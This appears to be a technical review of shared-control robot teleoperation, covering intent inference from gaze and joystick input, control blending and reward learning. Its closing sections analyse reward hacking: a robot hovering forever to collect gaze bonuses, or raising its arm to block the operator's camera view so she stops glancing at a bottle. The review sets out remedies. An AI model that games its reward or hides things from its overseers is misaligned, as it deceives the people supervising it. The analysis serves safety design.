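Genua and colleagues set P and Q to the same value. When none of the limits applies, the position with the lowest cost is therefore simply

p = Ĥ · p_h + (1 − Ĥ) · Σᵢ b(gᵢ) · gᵢ,

an average of where the operator is steering and where the goals are. Suppose the right cup stands 10 cm to the right of the left one, and the bottle 20 cm to the right. After the first observation, the robot pulls gently towards a point 3.3 cm to the right of the left cup's centre. After the second, it pulls harder towards a point 1.4 cm from the centre. That is a reasonable way to begin a reach, but the gripper still needs a belief very close to 1 to line up with the cup.

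### Policy blending and hindsight optimisation

The most common way to share control is simpler. In linear policy blending, the robot works out its own command for the most likely goal and adds it to the operator's:

u = α · u_robot + (1 − α) · u_operator.

This α is the robot's share and is unrelated to the smoothing factor above. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) report in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older methods, including automatic takeover, amount to blending with a particular rule for α.

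The robot's share of control depends heavily on the rule. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, kept α at 0 until the belief in the leading goal passed 1.2/n, then raised it steadily to 0.7 at a belief of 1.4/n. With three goals, these thresholds are 0.40 and 0.467. After the worried look, the belief in the bottle is 0.471, so the robot would take 70% of control and head for the bottle. The entropy rule would give it 4%. Gopinath and Argall chose their thresholds for their own tasks. A designer could raise them, but the robot would then start helping later.

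Javdani and colleagues point out that blending does not check the combined command, so two good commands can add up to a bad one. If the operator steers to the left of the bottle and the robot to the right, the average of their commands goes straight into it. The obstacle limit in Genua and colleagues' controller prevents this if the bottle is on its list of obstacles.

The other weakness of blending is that it usually provides no help until one goal is clearly more likely than the others. In an experiment where people used a robot arm to spear bites of food, a blending system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold for the first time, and it helped only 31% of the time. All the bites were on the same plate, so the robot could have moved the fork towards the plate and turned it the right way up without knowing which bite the person wanted.

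Hindsight optimisation makes use of this. It chooses the action a with the highest expected value over all the goals,

a* = the action a that maximises Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a),

and adds it to the operator's command. Suppose moving forward is worth 8 whichever cup she wants, and moving towards one cup is worth 10 if she wants that cup and 0 if she wants the other. With beliefs of 0.70 and 0.28, and ignoring the bottle, moving forward is worth 8 × 0.98 = 7.8 and moving left is worth 7.0, so the robot moves forward. With beliefs of 0.86 and 0.14, moving left is worth 8.6 and moving forward 8.0, so it turns left.

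Planning properly under uncertainty would mean considering everything the robot might learn later, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimisation is named for its shortcut, which is to assume that the uncertainty will disappear at the next step. The robot therefore never acts, or opposes the operator, just to learn what she wants.

People using hindsight optimisation reached their goals faster and with less joystick input than people using blending, in both the feeding task and a simpler grasping task. Participants preferred hindsight optimisation for feeding but had no clear preference for grasping. The advantage probably depends on how much of the task is the same for every goal.

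Genua and colleagues' controller combines the two ideas. Its last term is an expected cost over all the goals, much as in hindsight optimisation, but the factor 1 − Ĥ shrinks that term when the beliefs are uncertain. If the robot considers every goal equally likely, it does nothing, even when all the items lie in the same direction, whereas a robot using hindsight optimisation would already be moving towards them.

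### The warehouse experiment

Genua and colleagues tested their system with 20 participants, who used a game controller and a camera view to pick items from a container. There were six possible goals. In each trial, a participant picked three items in a set order, and the robot put each one away automatically. Each participant did two trials with each of three control methods.

One comparison controller left the participant in full control until the gripper was close to a target specified in advance, then took over. The other pulled the gripper towards all the items at once, with more weight on the nearer ones. The table gives averages per item, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

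| | Gaze and motion | Takeover near a known target | Weighting by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval time | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Distance the gripper travelled | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |
| "The robot understood my intentions" | 6.35 | 6.10 | 3.00 |

The differences in time, distance and input were all statistically significant. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the new system and the takeover controller on any question, including those about workload. Participants evidently did not mind the robot taking a much larger share of control (0.68 on average, against 0.23), but they didn't notice much benefit either.

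The results don't show how much of the improvement came from gaze, because Genua and colleagues did not test their system without it, though they plan to. The takeover controller did not infer the participant's goal, and the other controller inferred it only from distances, which were misleading because the items lay close together. The new system took 2.60 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence in an item, and it might have done so nearly as quickly from motion alone.

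Timing may explain much of the lead over the takeover controller, which had the right target from the start but did not help until the gripper was near it. Testing a controller that had the target and helped immediately would show the best time to expect from perfect inference. If that time were also about 4 seconds, better gaze tracking could save little more time.

### How much gaze adds to commands

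In Aronson and Admoni's 2022 study, participants steered a robot arm with a joystick to pick up one of two cups, and the robot based its help on their joystick input, their gaze, or both.

They first worked out when gaze ought to help. When a gripper is far from two cups that stand side by side, the best movement is the same for both, so the robot doesn't need to know which one the operator wants. Close up, the best movements differ, but so do the operator's commands, so the robot can infer her goal from them. Gaze helps only in between, where the best movement depends on the goal but her command is still the same for both cups.

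For an operator who can move in every direction at once, that middle stage should hardly matter. Aronson and Admoni prove a bound on the expected regret, which is how much worse the robot's action is than the best one. For two goals, an operator who follows the exponential model above, and mistakes that are costly enough,

expected regret ≤ R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (m − 1)),

where m is the number of possible commands, and R_min and R_max are the costs of the mildest and the worst mistake. With five commands and costs of 5 and 10, the bound is 0.26. Doubling both costs lowers it to 0.004. The more a mistake matters, the likelier the operator is to give a command that reveals her goal, and this probability rises much faster than the cost.

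This argument fails for many joysticks. A joystick with two axes cannot control all six ways an arm moves and turns at once, so the operator presses a button to switch between modes. In one mode she might move the gripper across the table, and in another raise, lower or turn it. While she lowers it, her command is the same whichever cup she wants, however well she chooses it. If she is looking at the left cup, the robot can shift the gripper left at the same time.

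The results matched this analysis. When gaze revealed the goal early, participants finished faster and used the joystick less with help based on both gaze and joystick input than with help based on the joystick alone. The extra help came in exactly the directions in which the two cups' positions differed. Adding gaze did not produce these gains when it gave no early prediction. Help based on gaze alone did worse than either of the others, as *Control Input and Natural Gaze for Goal Prediction in Shared Control* (Aronson, 2022) also reports. In many trials, the participant's gaze was never informative enough to identify the cup.

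In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni used 64 unassisted trials from HARMONIC, a set of recordings of people spearing food with a robot arm. People mostly watched the robot. Only 16% of looks went to any of the three marshmallows on the plate, and 10% of trials had no identified look at a marshmallow.

The researchers predicted the chosen marshmallow in three ways. One used the joystick commands, and another counted the looks at each marshmallow. The third used hidden Markov models, which learn the typical sequence of looks for each goal, including looks at the fork and the rest of the robot.

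| Evidence | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Joystick | 53.1% |
| Number of looks at each marshmallow | 57.8% |
| Sequence of looks | 67.1% |
| Sequence of looks, tested on new people | 59.4% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. Out of 64 trials, the sequence model was right in about nine more than the joystick. For new people the difference was only four trials, which could easily be chance. The predictions use all the data from a trial, so they are little evidence of how early each method succeeds, although gaze was also faster in the researchers' analysis.

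The sequence model was also too confident. It gave the right marshmallow a probability of at least 0.99 in half the trials, but the average over all trials was 0.64, so the other half must have averaged about 0.3 or less. Entropy arbitration would be risky with this model, because the robot could take nearly full control while heading for the wrong marshmallow. The joystick's predictions were less confident, with a median of 0.48, so the robot would have taken less control when they were wrong.

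Evidence from other studies on the value of gaze is mixed. Aronson and Admoni cite work by Razin and Feigh, who used recordings to predict the task. They predicted it better from the robot's motion than from gaze, and adding gaze to motion did not improve the predictions overall. In a tile-placing game studied by Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas, gaze-based help was better than deliberate hindrance but no better than giving no help. However, a robot that served items from a menu performed better when it used customers' gaze to start moving early.

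Gaze therefore seems worth adding when the operator's controls are restricted and several goals lie in the same general direction. In the warehouse experiment, participants could move the gripper in all three directions at once, so by this analysis gaze should have mattered less than with a two-axis joystick. But the six items were close together, which would have made early commands for different items hard to tell apart.

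A robot can also get better evidence of the operator's goal from the commands themselves. Gopinath and Argall let users ask the robot to switch to the control mode in which their next movement would reveal most about their goal. If the possible goals are cups standing side by side, for example, the robot would choose a mode with sideways movement. Eight people tried this with a joystick and with switches in a headrest. The assistance significantly reduced button presses with the headrest but did not shorten the tasks. People succeeded slightly less often with the assistance (148 of 160 trials) than when they switched modes themselves (94 of 96).

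### Inference without gaze or a list of goals

All these methods assume that the operator's goal is on the list. If it isn't, Bayes' rule still makes the beliefs add up to 1. Suppose she is steering towards a spoon that the software has overlooked, and the products of the likelihoods for the cups and bottle are 0.010, 0.002 and 0.001. The belief in the left cup rises to 0.77, although no goal on the list explains her behaviour well. A low total before rescaling is a warning sign. It is 0.013 here and was 0.43 in the first example. A robot could withhold help when this total stays low.

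*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) lists the operator's possible targets by using vision programs to find objects that stand out from the table in the robot's camera images, then discarding any that the gripper couldn't grasp. The software updates the probability that each remaining object is the target as the gripper moves, without using the operator's gaze.

They tested it on recordings of one person making tea, fetching medicine and packing belongings by remote control. In all 20 steps, the right object was among the candidates. The software settled on it after 3.7 seconds on average, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. That leaves plenty of time to help, mostly because this operator was slow. The 3.7 seconds exclude the 4.9 seconds that the vision programs needed first. In three steps the right object ranked first from the start, before the gripper's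 motion could have contributed. The prediction was least stable for one of three similar tea bags. After settling on the right one, the software kept to it for only 67% of the remaining time. Two identical cups might cause similar trouble, though they are much larger. Nobody has yet connected these predictions to a robot that helps, so the study shows only that the inference can work on real recordings.

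Other systems use vision-language models to interpret what the operator has done so far. Casper uses this history to choose a skill and an object, then asks the user to confirm before it acts. It needs no gaze, but its skills come from a fixed library. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu et al., 2026) instead describes the goal in free-form language. Its model receives the robot's camera images from four moments and a list of completed actions. It writes the current action, such as "pick up the apple", and the mission it serves, such as "put the apple on the plate". If the operator approves, the mission becomes the instruction for a vision-language-action model, which completes the task.

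Jia and colleagues trained the model on 5,500 robot demonstrations and tested it on another 550. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, its descriptions of the mission scored 0.82, and the best of six other models scored 0.56. In five real tasks with five trials each, people spent 34.6% less time steering with the model than when GPT-4o made the predictions, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. But the robot's policy moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so less steering didn't always shorten the task.

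Using a single picture from the start of the action instead of the four moments lowered the mission score only from 0.82 to 0.79. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the scene and the earlier actions, and little on how the operator moves. This works well for an egg beside an egg tray, because most people would put the egg in the tray, but it can't help with two identical cups, because nothing in the scene favours either one.

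The model also provides no reliable measure of its confidence, so the system can't use entropy to decide how to share control with the operator. Asking her to approve each mission is a sensible substitute, as long as she reads the mission before approving it.

### When the operator changes her mind

The arithmetic that makes beliefs firm also makes them slow to change. Each observation in the first example favours the left cup over the right by 0.30 to 0.12, or 2.5 to 1. After ten observations, the ratio is 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500 to 1, and the robot's weight is 0.999.

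Suppose the operator then decides that she wants the right cup. If her new looks and commands favour it just as strongly, each observation divides the ratio by 2.5. After five observations, the belief in the left cup is still 0.99 and the robot's weight is 0.95, so she has to work against an arm that moves steadily towards the wrong cup. After ten, the cups are equally likely. The robot still has a weight of 0.37, because the bottle is effectively ruled out, and it pulls towards the empty space between the cups. The right cup becomes more likely only after the eleventh observation. Smoothing does not remove this delay, because it weakens the contrary evidence as much as the original evidence.

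The robot's own movement can reinforce a wrong guess about the operator's goal. People tend to watch the gripper, so as it approaches the left cup, her gaze lands near that cup, and the software may count this as more evidence that she wants it. Aronson and Admoni report that feedback loops of some kind made the help arbitrarily poor in some of their trials. Her commands are better evidence at this stage, because she has to counteract the robot's movement to reach a different goal.

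One remedy is to allow for a change of goal before each update:

b̄(g) = Σ P(g | g′) · b(g′), summed over all goals g′.

P(g | g′) is the probability that someone who wanted g′ a moment ago now wants g. If the operator has a 5% chance of changing her goal at each step, split equally between the other two goals, the right cup becomes the most likely goal after four contrary observations instead of eleven. However, the robot never becomes quite certain. Its weight on the left cup levels off at about 0.91, however long she heads for it. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for a robot working near a bottle.

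Gopinath and Argall compared inference methods in 500 simulated trials in which the goal kept changing. A method with this kind of update identified the current goal 87.43% of the time, and one without it 59.15%. The two methods also scored the evidence differently, so the update may not account for the whole gap. Their own method did equally well (87.46%), and when the operator stops giving commands, all its beliefs drift back towards equality. A robot that has waited while the operator thought would then not resume its old course at full strength. The simulated operators always steered roughly straight at their goals, which real people don't.

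Bowman and Zhang (2025), in *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm*, try to detect when an operator switches goals by looking for sudden jumps in her hand movement. They replayed 600 recorded movements from 25 people and found about 17 jumps per recording when there were two goals. But they also found about 10 when there was only one goal, so most jumps must have other causes, such as hesitation or small corrections. In the two-goal task, picking something up and putting it down, the software changed its estimate of the goal about 29 times per recording. Simply choosing the nearest goal produced 12 changes, but an arm that followed either estimate would be exhausting to work with.

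A more direct sign is that the operator keeps steering against the robot. Kenny and colleagues mention a system by Zurek and colleagues that returns control to the operator when none of the goals it knows can explain her behaviour. In Jia and colleagues' system, the operator can take over steering, and the model then uses only what has happened since she did. The table example could use both ideas. If she steers away from the left cup for half a second while the robot is heading for it, the software could give her full control and reset the beliefs to equal. She would lose a second or two of useful help if she was only making a correction, but she would not have to wait for ten more observations to regain control of the arm.

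## Turning priorities into rewards, limits and choices between policies

Even after a robot has inferred which cup the operator wants, it has no estimate of how much she cares about the bottle. It could reach for the cup at once, or first take a few seconds to move the bottle away from the edge. To choose between these, it needs her priorities as numbers, such as weights in a reward function or a limit on risk.

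### Weights from rankings, corrections and marks

Engineers often write the reward as a weighted sum. In the form that *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022) describes, the reward in state s is

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each feature φ measures one thing about the scene, such as the gripper's distance from the bottle, and its weight w sets how much that thing counts. Inverse reinforcement learning can find the weights from demonstrations. It trains a policy using its current guess of the weights, compares the policy's behaviour with the person's, adjusts the weights and repeats. Training a new policy in every round makes this slow.

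The operator could instead watch two recorded runs and say which she prefers. Suppose run B takes 7 seconds longer than run A but keeps the gripper 10 cm further from the bottle. If each second subtracts 0.2 points and each centimetre adds w points, her preference for B suggests that 10w is more than 1.4, so w is more than 0.14. People's answers are not perfectly consistent, so the software can convert the difference in total reward into a probability that she prefers B, as the reward-learning method T-REX does. At w = 0.2, B's total is 0.6 points higher, and the predicted probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%.

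Rankings take a long time to collect when a real robot must produce the runs. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task. The user wanted the robot to pick up a bag of chips by the edge, but it often gripped the middle, where it could crush the chips. They used 20 rankings to teach a vision network which visual features mattered to the user, then rewarded the robot for matching those features of the preferred behaviour. This reward could rank further runs automatically, which cut the amount of human data needed to a fifth.

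A correction gives similar information during the task. If the operator pushes the arm onto a different path, the software can compare the features of the two paths and update the weights:

w ← w + η(φ_corrected − φ_planned).

Suppose her path stays 10 cm further from the bottle but takes 2 seconds longer. With η = 0.01, the weight on distance rises by 0.10, and the weight on time goes from −0.20 to −0.18. The change to the time weight may well be a mistake, because she may dislike delay as much as before and have accepted it to keep further from the bottle. If she was looking at the bottle as she pushed, the software could update only the weight on distance.

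Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest, as a direction for research, that gaze might help explain why a person gave a ranking or other judgement. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) found that the way people's gaze moved between two images helped predict how confident they were in their choice. Confident rankings could therefore be given more weight, although the study did not train a reward this way.

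The operator could also mark the bottle with a click. This would identify which feature to include, but not the size or sign of its weight.

### A teacher's gaze as evidence about reward

*Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether gaze helps to recover a reward from demonstrations. The 20 participants, half of whom had worked with a robot arm before, wore eye-tracking glasses. In one task, they poured pasta from cups into bowls. In the other, they were told to place a ladle either to the left of a red plate or to the right of a yellow bowl. The plate and bowl were side by side with a gap between them, so both instructions described the same spot. Participants demonstrated each task both by hand in front of the robot's camera and by physically moving the robot's arm.

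A person's gaze could indicate which instruction they had followed, even though the ladle's position could not. On average, people looked longer at the object named in their instruction. This difference was statistically significant except when experienced users moved the robot's arm.

Saran and colleagues described the reward for placing the ladle at x as a sum of smooth bumps, five for each object, with one at its centre and four around it:

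R(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ exp(−‖x − cᵢⱼ‖² / σᵢ²),

where cᵢⱼ is the centre of bump j for object i. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning then scores each possible reward function R:

P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R | G).

P(D | R) is the probability of the demonstrations D if the person were pursuing R. P(R | G) is a prior based on gaze G, and it compares the objects in pairs. If the person looked at object i longer than at object j, but R gives i a smaller total weight, R receives a penalty equal to the ratio of the looking times.

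Suppose someone looked at the plate for 6 seconds and the bowl for 2. Any reward that weights the bowl more heavily then receives a penalty of 3, the ratio of the two times. The paper sets the prior equal to minus the sum of the penalties. This is never positive, so it cannot be a probability, but it can be read as the logarithm of a probability. A reward that favours the plate would then start out e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as one that favours the bowl. The rule would also favour one object too strongly in near ties, since looking times of 2.1 and 2.0 seconds still give odds of almost 3 to 1.

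The table shows the policy loss, the reward the robot missed by not choosing the best placement. Saran and colleagues measured it over 100 simulated arrangements of the plate and bowl.

| Demonstrations | Bowl, no gaze | Bowl, with gaze | Plate, no gaze | Plate, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by hand | 0.486 | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.120 |
| 5 by hand | 0.678 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| 1 moving the arm | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.666 | 0.225 |
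| 5 moving the arm | 0.619 | 0.329 | 0.081 | 0.032 |

Gaze lowered the loss in all eight comparisons. The average reduction was 67.4% with five demonstrations by hand and 53.7% with five given by moving the arm. Without gaze, the losses for the bowl and the plate add up to about 0.7 in every row, so the method apparently favoured one object and got the other wrong. Four more demonstrations didn't help, because they were as ambiguous as the first. With gaze, the two losses for five demonstrations by hand add up to 0.07.

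This is good evidence that gaze can show which object a demonstration refers to, at least in a simple placement task, but weaker evidence about priorities. The instruction had just named the plate or the bowl, and people had to find that object to follow it, whereas nobody tells the operator to care about the bottle. Her gaze may also be harder to interpret, because a remote operator watches her gripper too. When people moved the robot's arm to pour pasta, they kept glancing at the gripper, and their gaze switched between objects 12 times as many times in total as when they poured by hand, though the demonstrations with the arm were also much longer.

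The bottle example shows a problem with the prior itself. Saran and colleagues explain that objects people look at more should have weights of larger magnitude, but their formula compares the signed weights. If the operator looks at the bottle longer than at the other cup, the formula therefore favours a reward for bringing the gripper near the bottle. Comparing absolute values would fix this, because gaze would then indicate only that the bottle matters, and her path around it would show that its weight is negative.

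Saran and Short's gaze loss for T-REX, described earlier, also combines gaze with reward learning. In *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) treated eye movements as actions and recovered the reward that people seem to follow when they search a picture for an object. That reward predicts where someone will look next but does not score arm movements.

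### Faces and brain signals

Unlike gaze, a person's face can indicate whether something is good or bad. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's faces as they watched an agent perform a task imperfectly, and trained a network to relate these reactions to the agent's rewards. The network could rank events in the task, improve the agent's policy from live reactions, and evaluate a robot arm's movements in a new setting.

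The brain also produces a characteristic electrical response when a person notices a mistake, and electrodes on the scalp can detect it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out that this response is involuntary, so collecting it does not interrupt the task. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, added it to the reward of a simulated arm that had to carry an object past obstacles:

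r_total = r_task + α(0.5 − p),

where p is the estimated probability that a person would consider the arm's last action a mistake. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without brain signals, 37% with α = 0.3 and 14% with α = 0.5. These averages are uncertain, because the reported spread around each is more than 30 percentage points. The signals also came from existing recordings of 12 people watching robot actions, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm's own mistakes.

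### The cup now or the bottle first

Once a robot has some measure of the operator's priorities, it still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose it has three options:

| Option | Time | Chance that the bottle falls | Cup delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cup now | 5 s | 4% | Yes |
| Move the bottle, then take the cup | 12 s | 1% | Yes |
| Stay still | 0 s | 0.2% | No |

With a weighted sum, delivering the cup might earn 10 points, each second might subtract 0.2, and a fallen bottle might subtract W. Taking the cup now is then worth 9 − 0.04W, and moving the bottle first is worth 7.6 − 0.01W. At W = 10, the robot takes the cup (8.6 against 7.5). At W = 100, it moves the bottle first (6.6 against 5.0). The better choice changes at about W = 47, and above W = 950 the robot should stay still. An error in W matters little near 47, where the two options are worth almost the same, but a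 robot that uses 10 when the operator's true weight is 500 takes a risk she would not accept.

A strict ordering puts one priority first and uses the others only to break ties. If the bottle's safety comes first, the robot stays still and never fetches the cup, because staying still has the lowest risk, 0.2%, and no other option ties with it. An engineer can avoid this by treating every option within one percentage point of the safest as equally safe. Staying still then ties with moving the bottle first, and the robot moves the bottle because that option delivers the cup.

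Under a hard constraint, the robot rules out any option above a set risk and picks the best of the rest. With a limit of 2%, it moves the bottle first, and with a limit of 5%, it can take the cup now. A limit of 0.1% rules out everything, even staying still, so the robot needs a fallback such as asking the operator. She doesn't have to say how many cups a bottle is worth, but she may find it just as hard to name an acceptable risk.

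For the bottle, a limit combined with a weighted sum seems most sensible. It also makes errors in reading her gaze less harmful. If the robot wrongly treats a flickering lamp as important, a limit on how close it may come causes a small detour, but a reward for approaching the lamp would draw the arm towards it. Genua and colleagues' warehouse robot had both gaze tracking and distance limits, but gaze affected only its beliefs about goals. Using gaze to choose which objects get a limit would be a small addition to such a system.

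People can also choose between complete policies. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe each policy by a few attributes and learn from a user's choices which attributes matter to that user. Their method avoids asking about policies that are worse than another in every respect. At the table, a policy that took 14 seconds with a 2% risk would be slower and riskier than moving the bottle first, so rejecting it would reveal nothing about the operator's priorities. Milani and colleagues tested the method in two environments with synthetic preferences and did not use gaze.

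### Shifting a policy without retraining it

Retraining a large policy whenever the operator's priorities change would be slow. If the policy already takes both actions some of the time, the software can change how often it takes each one:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(β · A(s, a)).

The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the old policy's average in state s. The new policy maximises its average advantage minus 1/β times its KL divergence from the old policy, so a larger β allows a bigger change.

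Suppose the trained policy goes for the cup with probability 0.7 and moves the bottle first with probability 0.3. Let the advantage be 1 for the bottle and 0 for the cup. (Subtracting the old policy's average would give 0.7 and −0.3, but only the difference between the two affects the result.) At β = 1, the bottle's score is 0.3 × e = 0.82, and its new probability is 0.82 / (0.70 + 0.82) = 0.54. At β = 2, the new probability is 2.22 / (0.70 + 2.22) = 0.76.

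In the earlier example, moving the bottle first is better by 0.03W − 1.4, which equals 1 when W = 80. Raising W to 100 increases the difference to 1.6 and the probability at β = 1 from 0.54 to 0.68. The software can make this change without new training, because the old policy's advantage is a weighted sum with the same weights as the reward. It only has to store one advantage for each feature and recompute the weighted sum.

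The old policy must already have some chance of moving the bottle, because an action with probability 0 stays at 0, and one with probability 0.001 rises only to about 0.007 at β = 2. Somebody also has to estimate the advantages, and a high β makes the robot act on the estimates even if they are wrong. At β = 5, an estimate of 1 makes it move the bottle first 98% of the time. The estimates assume that the robot returns to its old policy after this choice, so they become less reliable if the software changes every later choice.

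An engineer could let gaze set W, for example by raising it each time the operator looks back at the bottle. This is mathematically possible, but the experiments described so far used gaze to change a policy's inputs, training or estimated goal instead.

### Choosing between whole skills

Moving the bottle helps only if the robot finishes the job, so it makes more sense to compare whole skills than single movements. The same formula works if the advantage comes from the value of a complete skill lasting k steps:

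Q(s, skill) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ).

Here γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less, and V(sₖ) is the value of the state the robot is in when the skill ends.

The robot first needs a set of skills. Takizawa, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation*, obtained them by cutting demonstrations wherever the operator's gaze moved to a new object. The software smooths the gaze point with a two-second median, then makes a cut when both this point and the image around it change abruptly. It then finds the most common number of cuts for the task. If a demonstration has a different number, the software adjusts its thresholds for detecting these changes, 1% at a time, until the number matches.

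Of 280 demonstrations of three tasks (wrapping a sweet, moving a flask and opening a bottle), only one was cut differently from the majority, a flask demonstration where the operator looked at the destination before grasping the flask. Without the adjustment, 47 demonstrations differed. Including the image around the gaze point did not improve this result, since gaze position alone also left one that differed. These figures measure consistency, so a mistake common to most demonstrations would not show up.

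In the table task, the adjustment could remove the choice the robot has to learn. If the operator moved the bottle in only 10 of 100 demonstrations, the software would raise the thresholds for those ten until their extra cuts disappeared. Takizawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every demonstration has the same steps. The smoothing also removes most looks shorter than about a second, including many worried glances at the bottle.

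The cuts became part of GazeBot, a system Takizawa, Karino and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck*. For each skill, a network predicts where the operator would look, and the policy receives a 20 cm cube of the scene around that point. The robot moves to a suitable position beside the object, then makes finer movements relative to it. When objects or grippers started outside the range of the demonstrations, GazeBot put a pen in a cup in 10 of 12 trials, while ACT, a standard imitation method that doesn't use gaze, never did. Much of the gain came from the three-dimensional view, since a version with flat image crops around the gaze point succeeded in only 5 of 12.

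GazeBot runs its skills in a fixed order, starting the next when it estimates that the current one is complete, so it cannot deal with the bottle first. Reweighting could let it do so, but this is untested. The robot would also have to re-evaluate its choice of skill during each skill, or it could not respond to a wobbling bottle until the cup was in the gripper. A bottle 15 cm to the side of the cup would be outside the 20 cm cube, so the part of the system that chooses skills would need a wider view.

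### When a bonus stops the robot from finishing

It may seem simpler to give the robot a bonus whenever its gripper is near something the operator looks at. But this can make finishing the task a bad choice. Suppose the bonus is 1 point per step, the discount is 0.9, and delivering the cup earns 5 points and ends the task. If she keeps watching the cup, hovering beside it forever is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,

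twice as much as delivering it. Hovering for n steps and then delivering it is worth 10 − 5 · 0.9ⁿ, which keeps growing with n, so the robot always does better by waiting longer. A bonus below 0.5 would solve the problem here, but at a discount of 0.99 it would have to be below 0.05.

The brain-signal reward has the same weakness. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the arm receives 0.2 points for every step in which it does nothing objectionable. This may partly explain why the arm succeeded less often at that setting, although Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy signals and excessive caution.

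Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add such hints without changing the best policy. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a potential Φ(s) and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 2 near the cup and 0 elsewhere. Arriving at the cup earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Each step of hovering then costs 0.2, because 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Over an endless stay, the discounted costs add up to 1.8 and cancel the gain. The robot still gets an early sign that it is moving the right way, which can speed up learning. If the task ends, the final state needs a potential of 0 for the cancellation to work.

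For any course of action, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The value of every action in a state therefore changes by the same amount:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

This keeps the best policy the same, but it also prevents shaping from adding a priority. If the original reward ignores the bottle, no potential can make it worthwhile to spend 7 seconds moving it. The advantages stay the same too, so reweighting gives the same probabilities with or without shaping. The operator's concern for the bottle has to go into the reward itself or into a limit. A potential based on gaze could still help a robot learn to reach for the cup sooner, but Saran and colleagues did not use one in their reward-learning experiments, and neither did Saran and Short.

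### Steering the operator's gaze

If the reward depends on where the operator looks while the robot is working, the robot can increase its reward by changing where she looks. Suppose an engineer treats each of the operator's glances at a bottle as a sign of worry and subtracts 1 point for it. If she would glance at the bottle six times, the robot loses 6 points by leaving it alone. The robot would lose 1.4 points for the time it takes to move the bottle to safety, but might lose only 0.2 for raising its arm to block her camera's view of it. A robot trained to maximise this reward could therefore learn to block her view.

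In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose giving robots one reward for the task and another for the person's satisfaction. They warn that a robot able to improve someone's state of mind can also manipulate it. In a preliminary study, students were told to drive a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently. Onlookers who did not know the instructions rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. The robot's movements clearly influenced what people thought of it, although a person was controlling the robot.

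An agent can also learn to help a person by directing their attention. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to highlight information for a person supervising four delivery drones. The agent's reward falls when the supervisor's beliefs about the drones are wrong, with a weight of 100 for an error about whether a rotor works and 1 for an error about the distance to the target. Each highlight also lowers the reward by 500 per step. Ignoring discounting, a highlight that corrects the supervisor's belief at once is therefore worthwhile if the supervisor would otherwise miss a failed rotor for more than five steps. The trained agent often highlighted the right item, but not always. The supervisor was simulated, with gaze predicted by a network, so the study does not show how real people would respond.

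Rewarding the agent for what the supervisor knows is safer than rewarding it for where she looks, because hiding a failed rotor would leave her with a wrong belief and lower the agent's reward. The simulation records her beliefs, but a real system would have to infer them from her gaze, and she could look at a warning without understanding it.

Penalizing distracting actions, as Klößner and colleagues do for highlights, would discourage a robot from flashing a light at the operator. But the engineer has to list those actions in advance and would probably leave out raising the arm in front of the camera. Tsoi and colleagues suggest limiting how fast a robot may change a person's trust, but have not tested this. Such a limit would still allow slow manipulation, and the robot could block the operator's view without changing her trust at all. Using gaze only in a shaping potential would remove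 any gain from steering it, but the robot would then learn nothing about how much the bottle matters.

A better remedy is to learn the bottle's weight from gaze recorded beforehand, as in the ladle experiment, and then base the reward on what happens to the bottle. The robot can't influence an old recording, so blocking the camera would not increase its reward. The weight may go out of date, so engineers could update it between tasks but keep it fixed during each one. But a robot trained to maximise reward over many tasks could still learn that hiding the bottle during one task lowers its weight in the next. A second camera that the arm cannot block would make this harder, and the software could ask the operator about the bottle if she suddenly stopped looking at it.

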